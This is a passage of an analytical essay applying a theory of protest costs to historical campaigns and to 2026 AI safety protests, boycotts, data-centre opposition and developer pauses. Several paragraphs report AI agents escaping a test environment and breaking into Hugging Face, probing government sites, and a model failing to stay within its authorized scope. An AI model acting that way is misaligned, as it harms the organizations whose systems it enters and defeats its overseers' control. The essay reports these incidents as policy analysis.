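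Dow stopped making napalm when its contract expired in May 1969, but did not announce it. Months later, students at Notre Dame locked up a Dow recruiter to protest the product, as TIME's *Corporations* reported. An announcement would probably have ended most of the trouble. Dow may have kept quiet to avoid looking as if it had given in. If so, being seen to concede was a cost separate from the concession itself.

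### Pressure from inside the company

Many organizations, like Woolworth and the German drug companies, contain people who weigh disruption and concession costs differently. These divisions also let employees win changes with little outside protest.

In the 1990s, gay and lesbian employees of large American companies asked for health insurance for their partners, which married colleagues already had for their spouses. The sociologist Nicole Raeburn's *Working It Out* (2004) traces how this benefit spread. No major corporation offered it in 1990, but more than 200 of the Fortune 500 did by early 2004. Most of the Fortune 1000 companies that adopted it had first faced pressure from groups of lesbian, gay and bisexual employees. The number of these groups across the Fortune 1000 grew from 2 in 1980 to 69 in 1998.

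By June 2006 the count was 253 of the Fortune 500, according to the Human Rights Campaign, an American gay rights organization. CNN Money (2006) reports 263, citing the same organization, up from 28 ten years earlier. About half of the largest companies had changed, although voters had banned gay marriage in 26 of the 27 states that had voted on it.

Insuring domestic partners was cheap. AIDS Fund's *Domestic Partner Benefits Fact Sheet* says employers reported paying no more for a partner than for a spouse, perhaps because the partners were younger on average. Employees also paid income tax on the value of the benefit, which discouraged some from using it. As an advocacy group, AIDS Fund had reason to stress the low cost, but companies would hardly have adopted the benefit so fast if it had been expensive.

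Refusing to offer partner benefits also had a cost. A consultant told the Los Angeles Times, in *More Firms Offer Benefits to Gay Couples*, that job candidates were increasingly asking about these benefits, and that an interview "falls flat" without them. If 1 percent of a company's 10,000 employees each enrol a partner at $3,000 a year, the benefit costs $300,000 a year. If replacing a skilled employee costs $50,000, the benefit pays for itself when it prevents six such departures a year.

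Those six people do not have to protest, or even give their reasons, so losing them hardly counts as a disruption cost. It makes more sense to say that the concession cost was negative, as it was for some utilities that cancelled reactors. But then we would expect companies to have offered the insurance without being asked, and in 1990 no major company did.

The employee groups were probably effective because they told managers something they did not know. Managers may never have considered the question, or may have expected large medical bills. A colleague who could show them another company's figures would have lowered their estimate of the concession cost, much as news from a desegregated town reassured store owners elsewhere.

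Later adopters look like conformers, since they tended to follow the leading companies in their industries. Early adopters are harder for Luders to explain, because they faced little threat of disruption and had no custom to follow. King argues that disruption should matter especially in companies, because a few senior managers make the decisions. But employees can sometimes reach those managers without disrupting anything.

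The record of successes may make inside pressure look stronger than it was. Managers who were already sympathetic may have been more likely both to tolerate an employee group and to grant its request. Outside campaigns may also have helped by encouraging employees to organize. Soule (2021) listed the influence of outside activism on inside activism among the questions that still needed research.

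### Stalling and other options

A target can stall, make token changes, repress protesters, lobby or move away, all of which fall between conceding and holding out. Luders allowed for some of these responses in his description of vacillators, but targets of every kind use them.

Dow's dispute with shareholders over napalm shows how well stalling can work. In March 1968 the Medical Committee for Human Rights, which had been given a few Dow shares, asked the company to let shareholders vote on restricting napalm sales. Dow replied that the request was too late for that year's meeting and promised to study it, but the committee heard nothing for the rest of the year. In January 1969 Dow refused, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the refusal stand. A court ordered the SEC to reconsider in July 1970, and Dow then allowed a vote. According to the US Supreme Court's *SEC v. Medical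 Committee for Human Rights* (1972), less than 3 percent voted for the proposal. By the time of the vote, Dow had not made napalm for at least a year.

Even a target that expects to concede has reason to stall. The invented store discussed earlier would lose 6,000 by holding out and 5,200 by desegregating. Suppose its owner promises to study the matter and the students suspend their sit-ins while they wait, as Greensboro's students did. If there is an even chance that they never return, and he concedes at once if they do, his expected loss is half of 5,200, or 2,600. Even if they are certain to return, he loses no more than if he had conceded on the first day. Stalling backfires if the students use the time to organize or to raise their demands, as happened in Montgomery.

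A target can also grant a demand after making it worthless. At a meeting with Wilson in November 1968, Craig proposed moving the main powers of Northern Ireland's local councils to the central government over about three years. Ministers could then reconsider who should vote for councils that did little more than light streets and collect rubbish. Alice Bacon, a British minister, answered that if the councils would matter so little, there could be no objection to letting everybody vote for them.

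Sometimes a third party, rather than the targeted business, represses the protesters. At the University of Wisconsin in 1967, university officials called in city police against students who were obstructing Dow's interviews, and at least 65 people were hurt. Dow ran a public relations campaign, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*. Russell and Lamme found in *Business Responses to the Civil Rights Movement* that companies' responses to that movement ranged from setting up job training programmes to resisting integration, and that few companies took a public stand until the riots of the mid-1960s.

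The rule can account for all of this, as it did when the owner of the invented store considered removing the stools, but only if the researcher knows which options the target considered. If the researcher can add another option whenever the prediction fails, the reasoning is circular again.

### When opinions change

Doan remarked that 25 years earlier, during the Second World War, almost anyone would have accepted his reason for making napalm. By 1967 many people did not, although the product was much the same and the customer was still the American government. Protesters had persuaded part of the public to see the company differently.

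Comparing the two costs at a single moment leaves out how they changed over time. Suppose a movement's sermons, books and arguments lower a store's concession cost by 10 percent a year, starting from 10,400, while sit-ins would cost the store 6,000 each year. The owner holds out for five years and concedes after the sixth, when the concession cost has fallen to about 5,500. A researcher who looked only at the last year would credit the sit-ins, although they had been just as large in the years when they failed.

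Amenta and Polletta (2019) reviewed research on the cultural effects of movements, asked why some movements have had such effects, and called for closer links with research on the institutions that matter to movements. Luders's theory can include a change in opinion once that change has altered a cost, but it does not explain why opinion changed.

The historian Kevin Young (2024) argues that the civil rights movement won because it directly hurt the interests of white business owners, which suggests that persuasion mattered less than people think. Sidney Smyer's example supports this view, since he announced the Birmingham settlement while still believing in segregation. Persuasion seems to have mattered more for partner benefits, where there was little disruption and managers came to see the request as fair, or at least as normal.

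### How much the two costs predict

The theory predicts best when it only requires ranking costs. Someone who had read the Northern Irish minutes only up to 20 November 1968 could have predicted, without a figure for either cost, that ministers would give way on housing before votes for every adult. Ranking costs also explains why variety stores changed before restaurants, and why supermarkets gave up modified soya more readily than modified animal feed.

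The cost calculation is less reliable for predicting when a target will concede, because that depends on forecasts that targets revise and rarely write down. It also explains little when both costs are small. Dow and the first companies to offer partner benefits had little to lose either way, so a president's beliefs or a persuasive colleague could decide the outcome. And if nobody can estimate the costs until the outcome is known, the labels "resister" and "accommodator" only describe whether a target held out or gave in.

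## How much AI safety protest costs AI developers

The costs of the campaign against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, can be estimated before anyone knows the outcome. Its supporters want OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals to slow down or stop, and many fear that AI systems more capable than people could escape control and cause human extinction. So far these protesters have cost the companies very little, and residents who oppose nearby data centres have probably cost them much more.

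### The protests and who counted them

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, held its first protest that May, with a few people outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. In 2024 and 2025, members of Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began a hunger strike outside Anthropic that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi, who later founded Stop the AI Race, began a shorter one outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company paused its work.

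The protests of 2026 were larger but still small. In February, marchers in London wanted the chief executives of leading developers to support a pause publicly, according to Yeni Şafak. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) shows photographs of a July march between the three companies' offices. In September, protesters went on to City Hall and asked for a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen of them passed Dreamforce, a business conference with around 43,000 visitors.

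In October, a new nonprofit called Irreplaceable organized a national walkout to demand laws from Congress and a freeze on AI development (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*, 2026). On 14 November, protesters called for a treaty between the United States and China, according to the Greek site Enikos, which drew on Agence France-Presse. Five days later, others protested against Anthropic on its first day on the stock market. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* repeats the Guardian's counts.

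| Date in 2026 | Place | Crowd | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | London | More than 300 | Yeni Şafak |
| Saturday 11 July | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco | "Dozens", or about two dozen | Africanews; Torrez |
| Tuesday 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI | KQED |
| Saturday 14 November | San Francisco, with rallies announced in about 20 cities | About 150 in San Francisco | Enikos |
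| Thursday 19 November | San Francisco and New York | About three dozen and about 30 | UA.News |
| Weekend of 21 November | London | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

Reporters seem to have made most of these counts themselves rather than relying on organizers, who have a motive to exaggerate. But "hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so we can't tell from the London figures whether the movement there grew. The Saturday crowd in San Francisco was probably smaller in November than in July, even though OpenAI had disclosed in between that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The weekday protests there drew only two or three dozen people each.

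In late November Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic, and one other person joined him. He objected to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying it would be "bad press" for the company if he had to fast for more than 40 days.

### What a cancelled subscription is worth

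Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. OpenAI had not yet sold shares to the public. The table below assumes that OpenAI's revenue was $70 billion a year, close to Anthropic's rate, so the percentages are rough.

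| Cancelled subscriptions at $20 a month | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2.4 million | 0.003% |
| 200,000 | $48 million | 0.07% |
| 1 million | $240 million | 0.3% |
| 58 million | $14 billion | 20% |

At that rate, OpenAI would earn back the loss from 10,000 cancellations in about eighteen minutes. If all 150 people at the November rally had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $36,000 a year. The last row gives the number of customers who would have to leave to match the fall in sales at Woolworth's Greensboro store in 1960.

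Each student who sat at the Woolworth lunch counter in Greensboro took a seat from a paying customer, and nervous shoppers could avoid downtown. OpenAI sells over the internet, so its customers don't have to pass a crowd at its door to use ChatGPT. Staff who can't get into the building can often work from home. A rally can therefore cost the company little beyond some security, a disrupted afternoon and whatever the news coverage does to its reputation.

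Anthropic would be more sensitive to a very large boycott than its revenue suggests. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including about $70 billion within a year, slightly more than its annual revenue at the latest rate. Like Woolworth's rent, most of these bills would stay the same if sales fell. But the company could survive a bad year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculated from the accounts that it had $131 billion on hand before selling any shares to the public.

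### QuitGPT

The best-known AI boycott is QuitGPT. Young American activists launched it in late January 2026, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to a fund supporting President Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays MIT Technology Review. The campaign grew when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Its organizers want OpenAI's executives to stop such donations, and the company to refuse any part in mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They did not ask for a pause in AI development. "We are not an anti-AI movement," they said in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview on the site of Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information.

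The campaign's published total rose from 17,000 sign-ups in mid-February to 700,000 pledges, according to Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*, then to 2.5 million and later 4.5 million. These numbers do not all count the same thing. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, promised to stop using the app or only shared the news. TechRounder traced the figure to the campaign's own estimate from signatures, social media shares and app data.

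The organizers estimated that they had caused more than 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org had not verified. If the estimate was right and OpenAI earned the assumed $70 billion a year, the cancellations cost it about six hours of revenue. The organizers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but OpenAI had no listed shares from which to measure this.

App data give firmer evidence that some users reacted. After the Pentagon deal, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent and downloads fell by 13 percent, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. The organizers put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600 percent. Even the larger figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people normally remove the app. If one user in 10,000 does so on an ordinary day, a rise of 295 percent brings that to about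 four in 10,000. Removing the app also does not by itself cancel a subscription.

Some of the users who left would have left anyway. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding when he heard about Brockman's donation and cancelled. OpenAI could not have won him back just by granting QuitGPT's demands, so only part of his $20 a month counts as a disruption cost. Most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users pay nothing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* wondered whether free users who quit help OpenAI by saving it the cost of answering them.

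For people who want all developers to slow down, the larger difficulty is that customers may move to another developer. QuitGPT encouraged them to switch to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, and Claude gained subscribers. Black shoppers in Pine Bluff could leave Woolworth for a store without a segregated lunch counter, but someone who leaves ChatGPT over the pace of AI and subscribes to Claude is paying another company in the same race. Quitting AI altogether would send a clearer message, but few people who use it at work could do that easily.

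Organizations can withhold more money from AI developers than individuals can. At the University of Edinburgh, 500 people signed a call to cancel a contract that QuitGPT's organizers value at over $1 million a year. Losing it would cost OpenAI about as much as losing 4,200 subscribers. American cities had similar power when they refused contracts to companies in South Africa. A consumer boycott of Anthropic would miss most of its income, since subscriptions brought in only $6.9 billion of its $33.2 billion and the rest came from customers who pay by usage.

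### Opposition to data centres

AI models run in data centres, buildings full of computers that need large amounts of electricity and often water. Residents near a proposed site can stop one from being built, which a protest in San Francisco cannot do. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the research firm Data Center Watch found at least 75 American projects, together worth more than $130 billion, that were delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same period.

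Opponents did not cause all of those delays. Data Center Watch also blamed regulation and an ageing electricity grid, and the causes can be hard to separate. One firm withdrew its plan for a 250-megawatt site in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but cited changes to the zoning rules as its reason. Shortly before Anthropic filed its accounts, Oracle invoked force majeure over a New Mexico site meant for OpenAI, claiming that events beyond its control had disrupted the project. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, Raimonde attributes the disruption to regulatory setbacks and opposition from environmental groups.

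A delay in getting new computing capacity could cost a developer such as Anthropic far more than a boycott, because its customers have usually wanted more computing power than it had. If 1 percent of the capacity it needs for a year's sales arrived a year late, and it lost 1 percent of its revenue as a result, that would be about $680 million at its latest annual revenue rate. It would lose the same amount if 2.8 million people cancelled a $20-a-month subscription for a year. The loss of profit would be smaller, since Anthropic might not have to pay for capacity it did not receive and might find some elsewhere.

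Anthropic told investors that opponents had become more organized and that its prominence might draw attention to projects linked to it, according to the Brazilian site TNOnline. It was expanding its network of data centres abroad to reduce the risk. An analyst quoted by Financial Express expected companies to move blocked projects to other sites, which would take time and money. Wal-Mart did much the same when a town protested, though a data centre is easier to relocate than a shop because its customers do not have to live nearby.

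Residents and AI safety protesters also want different things, so only part of what residents cost a developer counts as a cost of refusing to pause. Pausing would presumably calm some residents by reducing the need for new data centres, but a developer can calm them more cheaply. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to pay for grid upgrades and for any rise in electricity prices that its data centres caused, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic commits to covering data center electricity cost increases* (2026). Microsoft and Meta made similar promises about the cost of new power infrastructure, according to Ftrain's *Anthropic says it’ll try to keep its data centers from raising electricity*. If such promises work, the developers will have spent money to build faster. If residents refuse the money because they do not want the data centres at all, they may slow AI down even though they did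 not ask for that.

### Employees and legislators

The September marchers also called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and push for international limits. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, and a team's resignation delayed it by a week, the company would lose about $129 million, based on its latest quarterly revenue of about $184 million a day. That is about the same as losing 540,000 subscriptions. A dozen people could cause such a delay if they were hard to replace.

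There is little public evidence that resignations have delayed a model in this way, and programmers may be getting easier to replace. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote 90 percent of its own code. An employee who leaves also gives up the chance to persuade managers from inside, as the groups that won partner benefits did. Some employees of AI companies have instead signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

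Protesters can also try to influence developers through legislators, as the walkout's organizers did. A legislator who sees a rally gets some idea of how many voters care, just as Wal-Mart learned from petitions which towns would fight. Two dozen people outside OpenAI are a weak signal, and simultaneous rallies in 50 cities are a stronger one, though still far short of the hundreds of demonstrations the Justice Department counted in the summer of 1963.

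Legislators have heard much more about data centres. Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans opposed building them locally, including 63 percent of Republicans, according to Spotlight PA (2026). By August candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres, as reported in Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. On 3 November voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. This opposition doesn't show that the same voters want developers to stop training more capable models, but it may make a law limiting AI companies easier to pass. According to Africanews' *US* (2026), Anthropic would probably face tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress in 2027.

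Investors did not seem alarmed. On 19 November, sixteen days after those votes, Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of $2 trillion, and the company raised about $81 billion. That price should already reflect the delays and laws that investors expected, so it does not show that opposition will cost Anthropic nothing. Investors evidently thought the company's growth would be worth much more than those costs.

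## What conceding would cost AI developers

How much a concession costs an AI developer depends largely on whether its rivals make it too. A developer that stopped training new models could keep selling its existing ones, so a pause may cost it less at first than halting production would cost an oil company. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can quickly switch to a better model, so its old models would soon lose buyers if rivals kept training new ones.

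### Five demands

Publishing safety documents takes staff time and causes a developer some embarrassment. When Anthropic applied to sell shares in October 2026, 93 of the 335 pages in its filing described risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Investors bought the shares even though those risks included human extinction.

Outside evaluators with employee-level access cost more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work. That averages $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's latest annualized revenue.

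A developer that withholds a finished model loses the model's sales and part of any lead over rivals. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws, from February to June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. At Anthropic's autumn revenue, a model that raised sales by a tenth would bring in more than $2 billion over four months, though the company was much smaller in February.

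A unilateral pause, in which one developer stops or slows its most advanced work while rivals continue, puts every future model at risk in the same way. In a pacing agreement, several developers slow down together, so each is delayed but does not necessarily fall behind the others.

| Demand | Main cost to the developer | Predicted response to protest alone | Predicted response if pressure becomes severe |
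|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety documents | Staff time, bad publicity | Conformer | Accommodator |
| Admit outside evaluators | Fees, loss of secrecy | Conformer | Accommodator |
| Withhold a finished model | Its sales, part of any lead | Resister | Vacillator |
| Pause alone | Future sales, rank, perhaps staff and investors | Resister | Vacillator |
| Join a pacing agreement | Delayed sales, legal risk | Conformer if rivals are bound, resister if not | Accommodator if rivals are bound, vacillator if not |

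Street protest has cost the developers little, so the middle column of the table should apply most of the time. In those cases, Luders's argument predicts that developers will accept documents and evaluators once these become customary, but will refuse to pause alone.

### If rivals continued

In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would still be six weeks ahead after a six-week pause, but a month behind after a four-month pause. The cost of a pause should therefore rise sharply once it outlasts the lead.

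Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considered disappointing and blamed partly on models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. Falling behind for a few months evidently slowed the company's growth but did not reduce its sales.

A delay may set a developer back further as AI takes over AI research. By thezvi's reading of its filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. A developer that starts six weeks late may stay six weeks behind, but its rivals get more done in those six weeks as research speeds up. If research becomes 50 percent faster, a six-week delay equals nine weeks of work at today's pace.

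Anthropic's bills would continue during a pause. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", so it would keep paying a competitor that had not paused. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could put Anthropic at risk of default under its financing agreements. But a pause would free some computers, which Anthropic could use to serve more customers.

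The effect on staff is harder to predict. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models might leave for a rival, but a pause might attract others. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practice (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

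Investors can put less pressure on Anthropic than they put on BP when it promised to produce less oil. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control one share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The company is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Investors could still sell their shares or refuse to give it more money.

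### What developers gave up in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the new policy Anthropic warned that some future safeguards might be impossible without collective action across the industry (Askayo, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026). We would expect a resister to behave this way, and the exception for a company with a significant lead makes sense, because such a company could lose a few weeks and still be ahead.

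OpenAI did pause training that summer, but protest had little to do with it. On 21 July the company disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of people had marched between the developers' San Francisco offices ten days earlier, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, six days later.

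In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

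A model that exceeds its authority can damage customers' systems and expose its maker to lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, so releasing it could have cost OpenAI more than withholding it. Similarly, some utilities had been better off cancelling a reactor than finishing it because costs had risen. OpenAI may also have lost only one version of the product, since thezvi was already expecting a GPT-6.2 by late October.

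After its models broke into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The federal government imposed other delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models. These delays showed each company what officials might do after another alarming model or accident, though they were not concessions to a movement.

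Under Luders's definition, the losses from an accident are not disruption costs, because no movement inflicted them. The losses that a pause would avoid are better subtracted from the concession cost. Protesters may have made accidents more expensive, though, by giving reporters and legislators a ready explanation of what went wrong. Anthropic told investors that a serious safety incident involving any developer's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Nobody has measured how much of that threat the protesters created.

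Anthropic's latest concession is harder to explain by accidents. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training. He said no incident had caused the delay. Its purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

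Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Those 100 are about 2 percent of its staff.

The November rallies and hunger strike cannot have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in its filing of 26 October. The company wrote there that the delay lasted more than a month and was meant to protect the weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that such measures could slow its progress against competitors and hurt revenue. Because the weights are Anthropic's most valuable property,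 the benefit of protecting them offset part of the concession's cost.

If the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $770 million, or roughly 1 percent of a year's revenue. Losing rank to competitors could cost more. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei said would recover some of the lost time.

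The company's shares rose 16 percent on 30 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the article. This is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little, because a major index added the shares the same day, which forced some funds to buy them, and anyone who had read the filing already knew about the delay.

The prediction that developers would resist a unilateral pause therefore holds for long pauses but not for short ones. Both companies stopped particular kinds of work for weeks, but neither stopped everything or committed to stay stopped while rivals continued. They behaved much like vacillators. The pressure came mainly from accidents, officials and the companies' own staff.

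### "We will pause if others do"

Alaga and Schuett proposed a joint settlement in *Coordinated pausing*, long before the summer of 2026. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and if a model failed, its developer and the others would all pause related work.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to pace it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slower pace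 now.

One signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, said the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. The committee meetings in Galveston did something similar for lunch-counter managers by letting each hear that the others were willing.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably that day. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

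Axios calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, which would make it harder to settle than the assurance problem the Galveston managers faced. Which of these problems the developers face depends partly on what they fear will happen if they keep racing.

Suppose two equal developers would each lose 4 billion in delayed sales by pausing. If only one pauses, customers worth another 10 billion move to its rival. A developer that continues expects to lose an amount R through accidents, lawsuits and new regulation.

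| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A loses 4 | A loses 14 |
| **A continues** | A gains 10 but loses R | A loses R |

If R is less than 4, neither developer wants even a joint pause. If R is between 4 and 14, both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, so neither would keep a promise to pause. If R is more than 14, each pauses even if the other doesn't.

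This could explain why OpenAI stopped on its own after its agents' break-in and resumed a few weeks later. An accident raises R, and new safeguards lower it again. It could also explain why the chief executives agree about pacing but do not go first. With R at 6, they would concede only if continuing carried a penalty of more than 8 billion, which only a government could impose.

The example leaves out a risk Anthropic described to its investors, that an accident at any company could bring a backlash against all of them. A developer that pauses alone would therefore still bear part of its rival's R, which gives it more reason to want an agreement but no more reason to pause first.

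### Antitrust law and the White House accord

A joint settlement made conceding cheaper for merchants in Texas. For AI developers, a joint settlement also creates a legal risk that a company pausing alone does not face.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as competitors agreeing to restrict output. If the court found that the agreement did nothing else, it would be automatically illegal, and safety arguments would probably not change that. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

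The wording of an agreement between developers could greatly affect its legal risk. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow capabilities collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second would be much safer in court but would leave every company free to race. Existing law gives joint research only partial protection, so the firm thinks developers may need the government's involvement or a new exemption.

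Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (AsiaOne, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

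Public statements of agreement may not amount to a contract or conspiracy, and the chief executives did not announce a shared timetable. But the suit makes setting one riskier. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

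On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is the nearest thing to a joint settlement so far, but it grants the kind of demand that costs companies least and does not require them to slow development.

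In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for more: a law to keep any significantly more capable new model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, with exceptions for safety work. The difference roughly measures how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. A few hours after the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as they proved their safeguards. They did not say what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

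A law would solve both the antitrust problem and the incentive to cheat. It could also give a chief executive an excuse to offer investors, just as the Civil Rights Act gave restaurant owners an excuse for desegregating.

### Why the chief executives might support pacing

The executives may simply be frightened. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei worked on AI risks years before he had a company to protect, and Anthropic gave something up through its delays. Yet he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he thinks developers can build it safely.

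People who share the fear can still find the response inadequate. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal.

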